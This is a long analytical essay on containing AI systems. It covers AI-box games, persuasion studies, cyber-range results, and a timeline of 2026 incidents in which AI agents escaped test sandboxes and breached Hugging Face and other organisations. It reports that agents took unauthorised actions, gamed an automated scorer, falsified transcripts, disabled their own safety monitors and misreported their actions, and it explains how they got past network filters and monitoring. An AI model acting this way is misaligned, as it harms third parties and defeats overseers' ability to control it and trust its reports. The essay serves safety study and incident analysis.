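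In a separate RAND paper, Vermeer finds that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably against a rogue AI that has already spread around the world. Disrupting the internet might slow it down, but would severely damage essential services and probably not stop it completely. Sending other AI programs to hunt it is speculative and could create new dangers. Once the AI has spread, R might be so long that no realistic P could exceed D + R. Detection and response therefore have to be complete while the AI is still on machines that people control.

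### When the attacker keeps improving

Ratings and failure rates from other fields rest on the assumption that the danger stays much the same. A TL-30 safe will be about as hard to open next year as it is now, since burglars and their tools change slowly. A reactor that has run safely for ten years is no more powerful than its design allows. But an AI might become more capable while it is contained, if its developers keep training it or let it improve itself.

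Suppose that an AI now needs an hour to get through its container, that its operators need 15 minutes to notice and stop it, and that it works twice as fast every four months. After eight months it would need only 15 minutes, leaving the operators no margin. Doubling the time it takes to defeat the container, or halving the operators' response time, would extend those eight months to a year. If a tripwire could stop the AI within one second, the margin would last almost four years, but it would disappear at once if the AI learned to avoid the tripwire.

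Unlike a reactor, an AI that wants to escape would also search for the flaw that its barriers share. The tsunami reached Fukushima's basements by chance. The 2% in the earlier example is therefore too optimistic for a capable AI, because it is based on treating a shared failure as an accident that happens at a steady rate. If a shared flaw exists and the AI can find it, the chance that all the barriers fail together could approach 100%.

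For the same reason, a container's rating should apply only to the system its operators tested. If they keep that system's capabilities fixed, the rating may remain useful for a long time, as a safe's rating does while burglars' abilities stay roughly the same. After each upgrade, they have to measure protection, detection and response again before the stronger system runs, since the first escape attempt may come during the test.

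## Tests of how long barriers and human gatekeepers hold

AI containers have no equivalent of the fifteen-minute rating given to some safes, which measures how long they resist a break-in. The oldest evidence of how long a container might hold comes from a game and concerns the human guard.

### The AI-box role-plays

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, devised a role-play for people who said that no AI could talk them into releasing it. He played the AI over text chat for at least two hours, and the other person played a gatekeeper who could let it out. If the gatekeeper still refused at the end, Yudkowsky would owe $10 in the first game, in March, and $20 in the second, in July.

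After these two games he wrote a fuller set of rules. Some help the gatekeeper. The AI player can't offer real money or make real threats, and wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily lets the AI out. Others help the AI player. The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up, can't consult anyone, and must accept the AI player's account of any test run on the AI. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can declare that the week has passed.

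The rule that lets the game skip ahead a week removes the delay that a temporary container is supposed to provide. A commenter on *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating*, an account of a later game, says that with a real AI the sensible reply to many offers would be to think overnight and ask other people. Yudkowsky wanted to test whether a superhuman mind could win over a person through text alone. His rules suit that question, but a two-hour game played under them doesn't measure how long a guard would last.

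AI box games, in which one person plays the AI and another the gatekeeper, have had mixed results. Bloom and Multicore list five games by Yudkowsky and 26 by Justin Corwin, and report that the AI player won many but not all of them. Yudkowsky's gatekeepers had approached him and had to listen for at least two hours, while Corwin approached his and set no time limit. Other people have played since. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports one win as the gatekeeper and one as the AI. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a game in which the gatekeeper gave in. In another game, a frustrated AI player lost to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting.

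Every gatekeeper who held out is a counterexample to the claim that gatekeepers always fail, at least against a human opponent. Even an unbroken run of AI wins would not prove that claim. If an AI player won five games out of five, the true chance of winning could still be as low as 55%, because a player with that chance wins all five about 5% of the time. After 26 wins out of 26, it could still be as low as 89%, which would leave about one gatekeeper in nine holding out. These figures also assume a random sample of gatekeepers, but the players chose each other.

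Nobody can check the games either, because Yudkowsky's rules let the players reveal only the outcome unless both agree to reveal more. He made this rule because he thought people who read a transcript would tell themselves they would have held out. Without transcripts, readers can't tell whether a gatekeeper gave in to something that would also work on a trained guard or just stopped caring about $20. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". He suggested that others run games in which the AI has to persuade a committee, which would help show whether several guards are much safer than one.

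The games give some reason to doubt people who are sure they would refuse. A real guard would also face a better persuader for much longer. A guard with a 90% chance of holding out in each two-hour session would have only a 12% chance of holding out for a 40-hour week, if the sessions were independent.

### How far AI can move people's opinions

Experiments with real AI systems and control groups are better evidence on human resistance. The largest comparison with expert persuaders is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, supported the work. In its four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations.

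In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted, typically for 14 minutes, with an AI or a person who tried to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

AI moved opinions further than every group of human persuaders. It beat ordinary participants by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9, the winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6. The debaters then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them, and were still 4.1 points less persuasive than the AI. Of the people who opposed a proposal before the chat, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

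In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to a charity. AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, while professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

These participants were not guarding anything, had no training or instructions to resist, and broke no rule by changing their minds about a policy. The figures therefore probably overstate how easily these models could sway a committed guard in 14 minutes. Even under these conditions, more than half of the initial opponents were not persuaded. But a superintelligence would presumably be far more persuasive than these models, and it would have more than 14 minutes.

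Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a restriction that the operators of a container could use. They made the AI write about as much as a debater, roughly 55 words per message instead of 294, and wait about a minute and a half before each reply. Its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, probably because it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. A narrow, slow channel therefore weakens persuasion, but in this case by only about 30%, which left the AI as persuasive as the best human group.

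A guard's suspicion seems to be an unreliable sign of deception. Whether participants felt that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false, with a correlation of 0.05.

The effect weakened much more with time than with the slower channel. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This supports making guards wait before they act on anything the AI tells them. But a wait of several months would rarely be practical, and the study did not measure how much of the effect remains after a day or a week. A contained AI could also keep talking to the guards during the wait, and the study leaves open whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

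### A simulated network attack

Persuasion matters only where a person can open the container. For software barriers, the closest evidence comes from AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that an AI tries to attack. The time an expert needs to get through one is a rough measure of how much skilled work the attack takes. If AI systems learn to do that work alone, barriers that depend on its difficulty will hold for less time.

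AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the same range in 6 of 10 attempts, double the rate of a month earlier. Ten attempts are too few to be sure that the model improved. If the two versions were equally capable, chance alone would produce a gap this large in the newer one's favor about 18% of the time. The count for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also rose, from 2 of 10 in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest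 models in UK cyber evaluation* to 3 of 10 in AISI's May results. The newer Mythos Preview also finished a second range, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts, and this is better evidence of real improvement.

These networks were easier targets than a well-run container. The AI started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and the AI lost nothing by setting off an alarm. The range therefore gives evidence about protection time (P) but not about detection time (D) or response time (R).

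Tests on real products suggest that real targets differ considerably from simulated ones. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at every level except the hardest, where neither solved anything, and most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that skeptics make a similar point, noting that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its launch caused no catastrophe.

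### Why task length is not a hazard rate

AISI also measures progress with a time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. It estimated a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on cyber tasks.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, which means task length grows by a factor of about 5.9 in a year rather than about 2.8. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend. AISI says it is unclear whether they mark a new trend or a one-off jump.

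According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the research firm Lyptus separately estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. This falls between AISI's two figures. Ten professional security experts took part in Lyptus's tests.

AISI's test is also nearly too easy to measure the newest models. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI limits how much text a model can process on each task, so the published horizons understate what the models can do. Without the limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a horizon.

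The hazard rate of escape can rise faster or slower than task length, so it may not double every 4.7 months even if task length does. The rising-hazard calculation, in which the hazard doubled every four months, assumes a similar link between the two.

Suppose an expert would need 64 hours to get out of a particular container, and a model's odds of success fall to a quarter each time a task's length doubles. The model's chance of success per attempt then depends on its horizon as follows.

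| Model's 80% time horizon | Chance of success per attempt |
|---|---|
| 4 hours | 1.5% |
| 8 hours | 5.9% |
| 16 hours | 20% |
| 32 hours | 50% |
| 64 hours | 80% |

Doubling from 4 to 8 hours almost quadruples the chance of escape, while doubling from 32 to 64 hours multiplies it by only 1.6. At one doubling every 4.7 months, the model would go from the top of the table to the bottom in about 19 months.

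The hazard of unrecovered escape (L) also depends on how often the AI tries to escape and how often its operators catch it. For the model with a 20% chance per attempt, L is 0.002 a year if it tries once a year and its operators catch 99% of its escapes in time. If it tries ten times a year and nobody is watching, L is 2 a year, a thousand times higher, though its horizon is the same.

The horizon also measures tasks by how long they take an expert, not the AI. The AI might need much less than 16 hours, or more, for a task that takes an expert 16 hours, and operators need the AI's time to know how fast they have to react.

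### How often systems overstep when they can

A cyber range shows what an AI can do when told to attack. The hazard also depends on whether the AI oversteps without being asked, and AISI accidentally collected some evidence on this.

In July 2026, AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times across seven models. It had deliberately given the AI agents internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers, which are filters against misuse, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that were outside the scope of the test and directed at real people and organizations. AISI found no evidence that these actions caused harm.

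Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). The remaining five models took none in 44 combined runs.

These percentages are rough even for this one test. Most of the actions belonged to a single sustained effort, and later agents reused things an earlier one had left behind, so the runs were not independent. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. That may have raised the count, although agents also overstepped in some runs with a correct prompt. AISI doesn't know how far the agents understood that their actions were real.

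The test provides little evidence about the strength of barriers, because AISI had left the route to the internet open and no agent tried to break out of its sandbox. But it shows that people containing an AI can't rely on it to stay within limits that nobody enforces. AISI draws the same lesson for its own tests, and now plans to require staff to justify internet access each time.

The rate in ordinary use may be far lower. Anthropic had Claude search 9.2 million of its transcripts, which an earlier scan had flagged, for breaches similar to four it already knew about, and found no others as serious. But AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

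The July runs also give a rough estimate of detection and response times. The unsanctioned activity took place between 25 and 28 July, so some of it may have gone unnoticed for up to three days. AISI stopped every run within about an hour of the alert, which came from general security monitoring because nobody had built a system to watch the test live. In the most serious case, the agent needed approval from a real human gatekeeper, a volunteer software maintainer, who refused. However, AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

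### Timing escape and detection together

After its April tests, AISI said it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. These would begin to measure how quickly defenders respond, but as of late October 2026 its blog listed no results from such a range. Its October posts cover security changes to its test environment and an investigation of why Mythos 5 behaved as it did. AISI has also studied sandboxes and monitoring separately. A benchmark it released in March measures whether agents can break out of sandboxes, and in July it described its attempts to defeat AI companies' monitoring systems.

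A combined test would time the AI and its guards together. Researchers would run many copies of one container, each connected to a fake outside world in which the AI could do no real harm. The usual operators would watch them on normal shifts, without knowing when an attack might start. Some copies would hold a harmless program, to measure how often the operators raise false alarms.

For each copy, the researchers would record when the AI first got past a barrier, when somebody noticed and when the operators stopped it. They would also need to know when the harm would have become irreversible, which they can't observe if the operators stop the AI first. So they could let a duplicate of each escape continue in the fake world with nobody intervening. They would get P from the duplicates, and D and R from the times recorded for the original copies.

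Copies that never escape count too, since each day without an escape is evidence of a low hazard. Suppose that 20 copies run for up to a month each, for a total of 500 days. There are six escapes, and the operators respond too late to one of them. That gives an L of 1 in 500 per day, or 0.73 a year, and a 48% chance that containment lasts a year if the hazard is constant. Because the estimate is based on a single unrecovered escape, it could easily be several times too high or too low.

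A test with no failures would also be limited evidence of safety. If no unrecovered escape happens in 500 days of operation, L could still be as high as 2.2 a year, at 95% confidence. Showing that L is below 0.1 a year would take 30 years of operation without a failure. A hundred copies running in parallel could accumulate that in under four months, but they would share any flaw in the container, and the test would not show how the AI behaves after those months.

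Long test runs matter because some behavior appears late. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* says that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before wider internal use of its AI agents, yet the most worrying behavior appeared only afterwards, in monitored use. An AI might also recognize a test and wait for it to end. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out which organization was running it, despite precautions.

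Researchers could partly get around this by telling the AI to escape in half of the copies. They could use those copies to measure its ability to escape, and the others to measure how often it tries unprompted. If the operators reliably stop an AI that is trying its best, the container should provide useful time with that AI whatever its goals are. An AI that holds back against instructions would still make the container look more secure than it is. The fake world is also a container, so Babcock and colleagues' warning that such tests may not be safe applies here too.

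## How quickly the containment failures of 2026 were noticed and stopped

In 2026, AI agents broke out of several real test environments, and there are records of when they broke out and when people reacted. These incidents are the closest thing so far to a timed test of containment and the people monitoring it. In the best-documented one, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face removed the agents a week before OpenAI realized they were its own.

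### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI agent can find and exploit software flaws. It had turned off its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes that had no direct internet access but could reach an internal server that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a very persistent research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The research model did most of the damage.

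Agents misused the package server for weeks in May and June 2026. On 12 May one of them left a note there asking other agents for a file, and by 26 May some had used the server to reach the internet. An internal team saw signs of both around that time. On 26 June agents gave themselves administrator rights on the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using the server as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

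The agents carried on until their traffic crashed the server late on 4 July. This time responders found the takeover, took the server offline and rebuilt it. The new server came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the new server came online. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or see why it mattered.

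The agents soon built a new one. About 1,200 of them used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, so they looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how that program worked.

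At 04:38 on 11 July, an agent first obtained internal data from Hugging Face's production system. At 16:07 an agent ran its first command there. Within another 13 hours agents had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. About 700 of the 1,200 agents took part.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including those coordinating the attack. METR thinks an outside process probably killed them, but doesn't know why. It can't have been a response to the attack, because OpenAI had not noticed the attack yet. Activity had already dropped a good deal by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, so if METR is right, the attack ended partly by accident.

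On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken in, and said it did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. While investigating the alert on 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's AI agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in. This showed OpenAI that its own agents had carried out the break-in, and it made the finding public on 21 July.

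### The dates side by side

OpenAI's public list had reached 19 incidents by mid-October, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026), which draws on reporting by Fortune. OpenAI had just added four from June, three of which it had discovered only in August or September. *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) describes one of the four, in which a model with no funds for a coding task spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet and left this out of its report. In another, a model asked to look up public information downloaded 147,451 rows from an organization's private tables.

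OpenAI's agents also reportedly got into a US Medicare portal in June. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organizations in tests going back to April, and a Google case reportedly dates from a test in May. The dates for these cases are less certain than those for the Hugging Face case, which the attacker's developer, the victim and outside investigators have all reconstructed. A dash in the table means there is no firm date.

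| Case | First unauthorized act | Who noticed | Noticed | Stopped | Those affected told | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package server | 26 June (takeover) | OpenAI | 27 June | 5 July | OpenAI's own server | Administrator rights taken, server crashed |
| Hugging Face | 8 July (internet), 11 July (break-in) | Hugging Face | About 11 July | 13 July | 20 July | Credentials, private code and some private data copied |
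| OpenAI's research systems | 9 July | OpenAI | 19 July | From 19 July | OpenAI's own systems | 956 stored secrets read |
| Stranger's crypto wallet | 26 June | OpenAI | September | Single act | Public told in October | Test currency spent |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI | August | — | 10 September | Unauthorized access |
| Anthropic's three breaches | From April | — | By 30 July | — | Public told 30 July | Three organizations breached |
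| OpenAI training run | 20 September | OpenAI | By 25 September | By 25 September | Public told by 25 September | Agent got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot |

The delays varied widely. OpenAI noticed the takeover of its package server within about a day but took more than nine weeks to discover the wallet payment. It took at least six weeks to learn about the Medicare portal incident, and the government heard about it twelve weeks after the event.

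### Who noticed first

In the most serious case, the victim, Hugging Face, noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face stopped the attack two days after detecting it. That would put detection on 11 July, the day of the break-in and eight days before the alert at OpenAI.

Hugging Face credits an AI tool that sorts its security alerts with detecting the attack, but the company probably did not grasp the attack's scale at once. According to its later technical report, as summarized in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), several layers of its security produced signals, but nobody connected them or raised their priority while the attack was running. 11 July was also a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one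 reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That is true of the activity that set off the alert on 19 July, but its later report shows that this was a separate set of actions against OpenAI's own systems. By then, the agents had been on the internet for eleven and a half days. OpenAI might have cleaned up its network and never made the connection if it had not been able to compare the files the agents left behind with Hugging Face's own investigation.

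In most of the other cases in the table, the developer seems to have found out first. But OpenAI discovered several of them only weeks or months later, while searching its old records for misbehavior, and by then there was nothing left to stop. Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026), quoting Reuters, reports that by the start of October OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. An organization that hears of a break-in from the company responsible did not detect it in time, and perhaps never would have.

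### Whether detection beat the harm

At Hugging Face, the agents took about eleven and a half hours to get from the first leaked data to the first command, and up to 13 more to reach administrator access. A defender who spotted the leak and reacted within eleven hours would have prevented most of the damage. Detection and response took about two days, far longer than the protection time.

The alert of 19 July gives a more exact measurement, because OpenAI's report times it to the minute.

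- 12:03: the monitoring tool raises the alert.
- 14:43: agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, some of them for OpenAI's own security tools.
- 15:59: agents gain full control of an underlying machine.
- 16:48: an agent creates an administrator account for itself.
- 17:34: an agent solves the task it had been given in the first place.
- 17:37: responders begin to stop the runs.

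The response took 5 hours and 34 minutes. The worst of the harm came after the alert, so noticing the failure did not prevent it.

OpenAI has since set a target for its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of surfacing worrying activity. If the people on call can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are supposed to pause the work. On 19 July, if the alert had gone off at the same moment, that would have meant a pause by about 13:03, an hour and forty minutes before the agents read the secrets. A one-hour response would therefore have been fast enough, at least against these agents.

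OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring, which checks its models' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents' reasoning was quite open about what they were doing. But OpenAI built this monitoring knowing what had happened, and monitors usually perform well when tested on the incident that prompted them.

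The larger problem is that a warning came two weeks before the attack. By 27 June, responders knew that agents had turned the package server into a message board and a route into the network. Detection had taken about a day, but the response took eight more because somebody decided that the run could continue, and the run ended only when the server crashed. Response time includes the time people need to decide that something is an emergency, and a faster alarm does not shorten that.

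How long a failure lasted also depends on what counts as stopped. OpenAI began halting the ExploitGym runs on 19 July. It reported that it had shut down all work with that family of research models by 23 July, then found one more version, which it shut down on 29 July. These agents made no known attempt to preserve themselves, so the extra ten days did no harm. If a system were trying to survive, the failure would continue until its last copy was shut down.

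### What the failures cost

No one died in these failures, and the damage was modest for an attack of this size. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets apparently connected with the tests they were trying to pass. The agents had gained the ability to change Hugging Face's code, but a review found no unauthorized changes and no tampering with the company's published software. The company replaced its credentials and rebuilt the machines.

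OpenAI's account sounds worse. In it, the company's agents ran code on 41 production machines and copied four private code repositories. This is compatible with the other account, which describes what customers lost rather than what the agents obtained.

However, a breach can be survivable without being reversible. People can replace a stolen password, but they can't undo the copying of private code, so the Hugging Face breach was probably, strictly speaking, an unrecovered escape. The race model treats every unrecovered escape as the end of the race, and this one plainly wasn't. That is good news about 2026, but it depended on the agents' goals, since they used two days of free access to a major company's network to look for hints about a test.

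### What the record leaves out

The table contains only failures that somebody found. YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026) reports that California sued in November, alleging that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing and missed warnings before July. No court has tested the allegation, and the figure depends on what one counts as losing control. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

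The known delays are also too short, since incidents that take a year to find are not in the record yet. Most of the incidents on OpenAI's list took place in May or June, but this may not mean that things improved over the summer, because later incidents have had less time to be found. Suppose that finding an incident takes three months on average, with a constant chance of discovery. By mid-October, people would have found about 74% of the incidents from mid-June and only 28% of those from mid-September, so recent months would look safer even if nothing had changed.

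The tests were unusual. OpenAI had turned off its safeguards, and 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board. OpenAI found in early experiments that the instructions and software it uses in its products can reduce the agents' tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold. Anthropic's breaches also happened in tests that somebody had set up wrongly.

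The rate of misbehavior in July is probably a poor guide to ordinary use. But a low rate is less reassuring with so many agents. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands. If 20,000 agents each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of going out of bounds, there would be an 86% chance that at least one did. In July, one agent was often enough to cause a problem. For example, a single agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board, where the others could find them.

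The mistakes in the setup are also evidence about containment, because people will set up future containers and make mistakes in those too. Barriers fail because of flaws, so it would be odd to discard a failure because the barrier had one. But the misconfigured tests can't show how long a well-built container would have lasted.

The containment failures of 2026 also don't show how people would fare against an AI that tried to stay hidden. The agents in July were noisy. They crashed a server, left credentials in a public account and discussed their plans in plain words. OpenAI saw little sign that they wanted to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to the automated scorer. Even so, they incidentally made detection harder. According to noze, a simple search of Hugging Face's logs found only a quarter of the secrets the agents had taken, because they had encoded their traffic.

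The agents also experimented with falsifying their own records. METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, where an agent had made it look as if it had run a different command. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its scorers and monitors use. Both statements can be true if the monitors use a separate record, but reliable monitoring then depends heavily on preventing the agents from altering that record.

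Two later cases, from early October, are more worrying for detection. NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors* reports that one agent, told not to send messages on the workplace chat app, took this as permission to switch off alerts meant for the security team. Three days later, another removed its own monitor while copying some code, then told the programmer that it hadn't. OpenAI said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation. The agents may just have read their instructions overeagerly, but the motive hardly matters for detection time, because a monitor can't raise an alert once it is off.

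The most serious limit of this evidence is that the 2026 detection times depend on how fast and how openly these particular agents worked. A stronger AI, able to do irreversible harm, would presumably work faster, and it might understand that it should wait for a better moment. Two days was survivable at Hugging Face because the intruders had no use for the time beyond their test. The record supports confidence in surviving this kind of failure by this kind of system, but I would not extend that confidence much further.

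### What preparedness would have required

RAND Europe's 2025 report on preparing for AI loss-of-control incidents divides the work into detection, escalation and containment. Of these, OpenAI was weakest at escalation before the attack. A tool detected the problem on 27 June and responders understood roughly what the agents were doing, but the warning did not reach anyone who treated it as a loss of control. Containment was the next weakest, since staff who wanted to stop the evaluation on 19 July had no quick way to stop every run at once. OpenAI is now building tools to do that. It is also writing rules on which kinds of behavior must be reported to senior staff and who has the authority to pause the work, and it wants evaluations to shut down automatically if nobody answers an alert.

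Apollo Research's *Loss of Control Playbook*, also from 2025, puts more weight on deciding beforehand where a system may run, what tools it has and what permissions come with them. On the package server, for example, many workloads shared one login, which let agents with separate tasks write to the same place, and the message board grew from there. A separate login without permission to leave files would have taken little effort and might have kept 1,200 agents from finding each other.

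When Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The staff switched to an open model on their own machines and did in hours what would usually take days. The company now advises defenders to have such a model ready before an incident.

METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings. For its own inquiry at OpenAI, METR's investigators spent six days on site and read more than a thousand transcripts, mostly with the help of AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact what they published, although METR says it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what the report notes. The inquiry covered what the agents did and why, but not how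 OpenAI investigated and responded, so the public account of the decision on 27 June to let the run continue still comes from OpenAI.

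## How the time was used, and whether its lessons carry over to stronger systems

The agents that escaped in 2026 did little irreversible harm, so their developers had time to respond. On the time-buying view, the value of that time depends entirely on how people use it. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped part of their work that year, and OpenAI published detailed accounts of what it changed before resuming.

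### What changed during the pauses

OpenAI had already withdrawn and restored one model before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. Staff used it on a limited scale and under monitoring. Earlier models had given up when they met a barrier, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. On one task, its instructions were to post its results only to Slack, but it instead followed a request for public submissions from the public contest it was working on. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted its method online. OpenAI quickly closed the submission. The leak was harmless, but OpenAI couldn't undo it because other contestants had already seen the method, and several later records built on it.

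Before restoring access, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it, and gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing. Then it replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. That label seems generous, because the misses included failed attempts to enter other employees' machines without a good reason, and a command that would have killed every process the model could reach on its machine if the command hadn't timed out.

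OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day it discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The company's monitoring had focused on internal use and the largest training runs, and did not cover every run in which a model could use tools. So OpenAI had learned to supervise a persistent model while other persistent agents ran with less supervision elsewhere in its work.

After the attack, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, and reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced a further slowdown. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer.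 Meanwhile, OpenAI put model-written code in stronger sandboxes, removed vulnerable shared services, and redesigned its network so that one compromised part would not open a route to the internet. It extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. It moved safety and alignment work into the new environments first.

The pause was narrow. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place, while some smaller experimental runs remained on hold.

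The new barriers failed within a month. On 20 September a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. It used the time to attack its own defenses with teams of AI agents. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, which let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these problems, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October.

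OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which is a weaker claim than having found no route. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research earlier in the year had found several more weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

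Detection improved much more clearly than the barriers did. In July, the agents had been on the internet for eleven and a half days before OpenAI's alert. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in September the alert came within 15 minutes, and a responder began reviewing it three minutes later. In OpenAI's replay of the July attack, the new monitors raised an alert about half an hour after the agents escaped. The September case is better evidence than the replay because OpenAI didn't know about it when it designed the system, but it is only one case.

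Stopping the agents should now be faster too. OpenAI has built a system that cuts off further model output within 35 seconds of a stop command. Detection and response would take about 46 minutes if an alert took 15 minutes, staff used all 30 minutes allowed for ruling out a false alarm, and the stop took 35 seconds. If an AI needs eight hours on average to do irreversible harm, as in the earlier illustration, the operators would be too late about 9% of the time, rising to 61% for an AI ten times as fast.

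More time has not yet led to the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release it in October, but The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company was shelving the model because it had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 November, still lists it as an example of a model the company is holding back.

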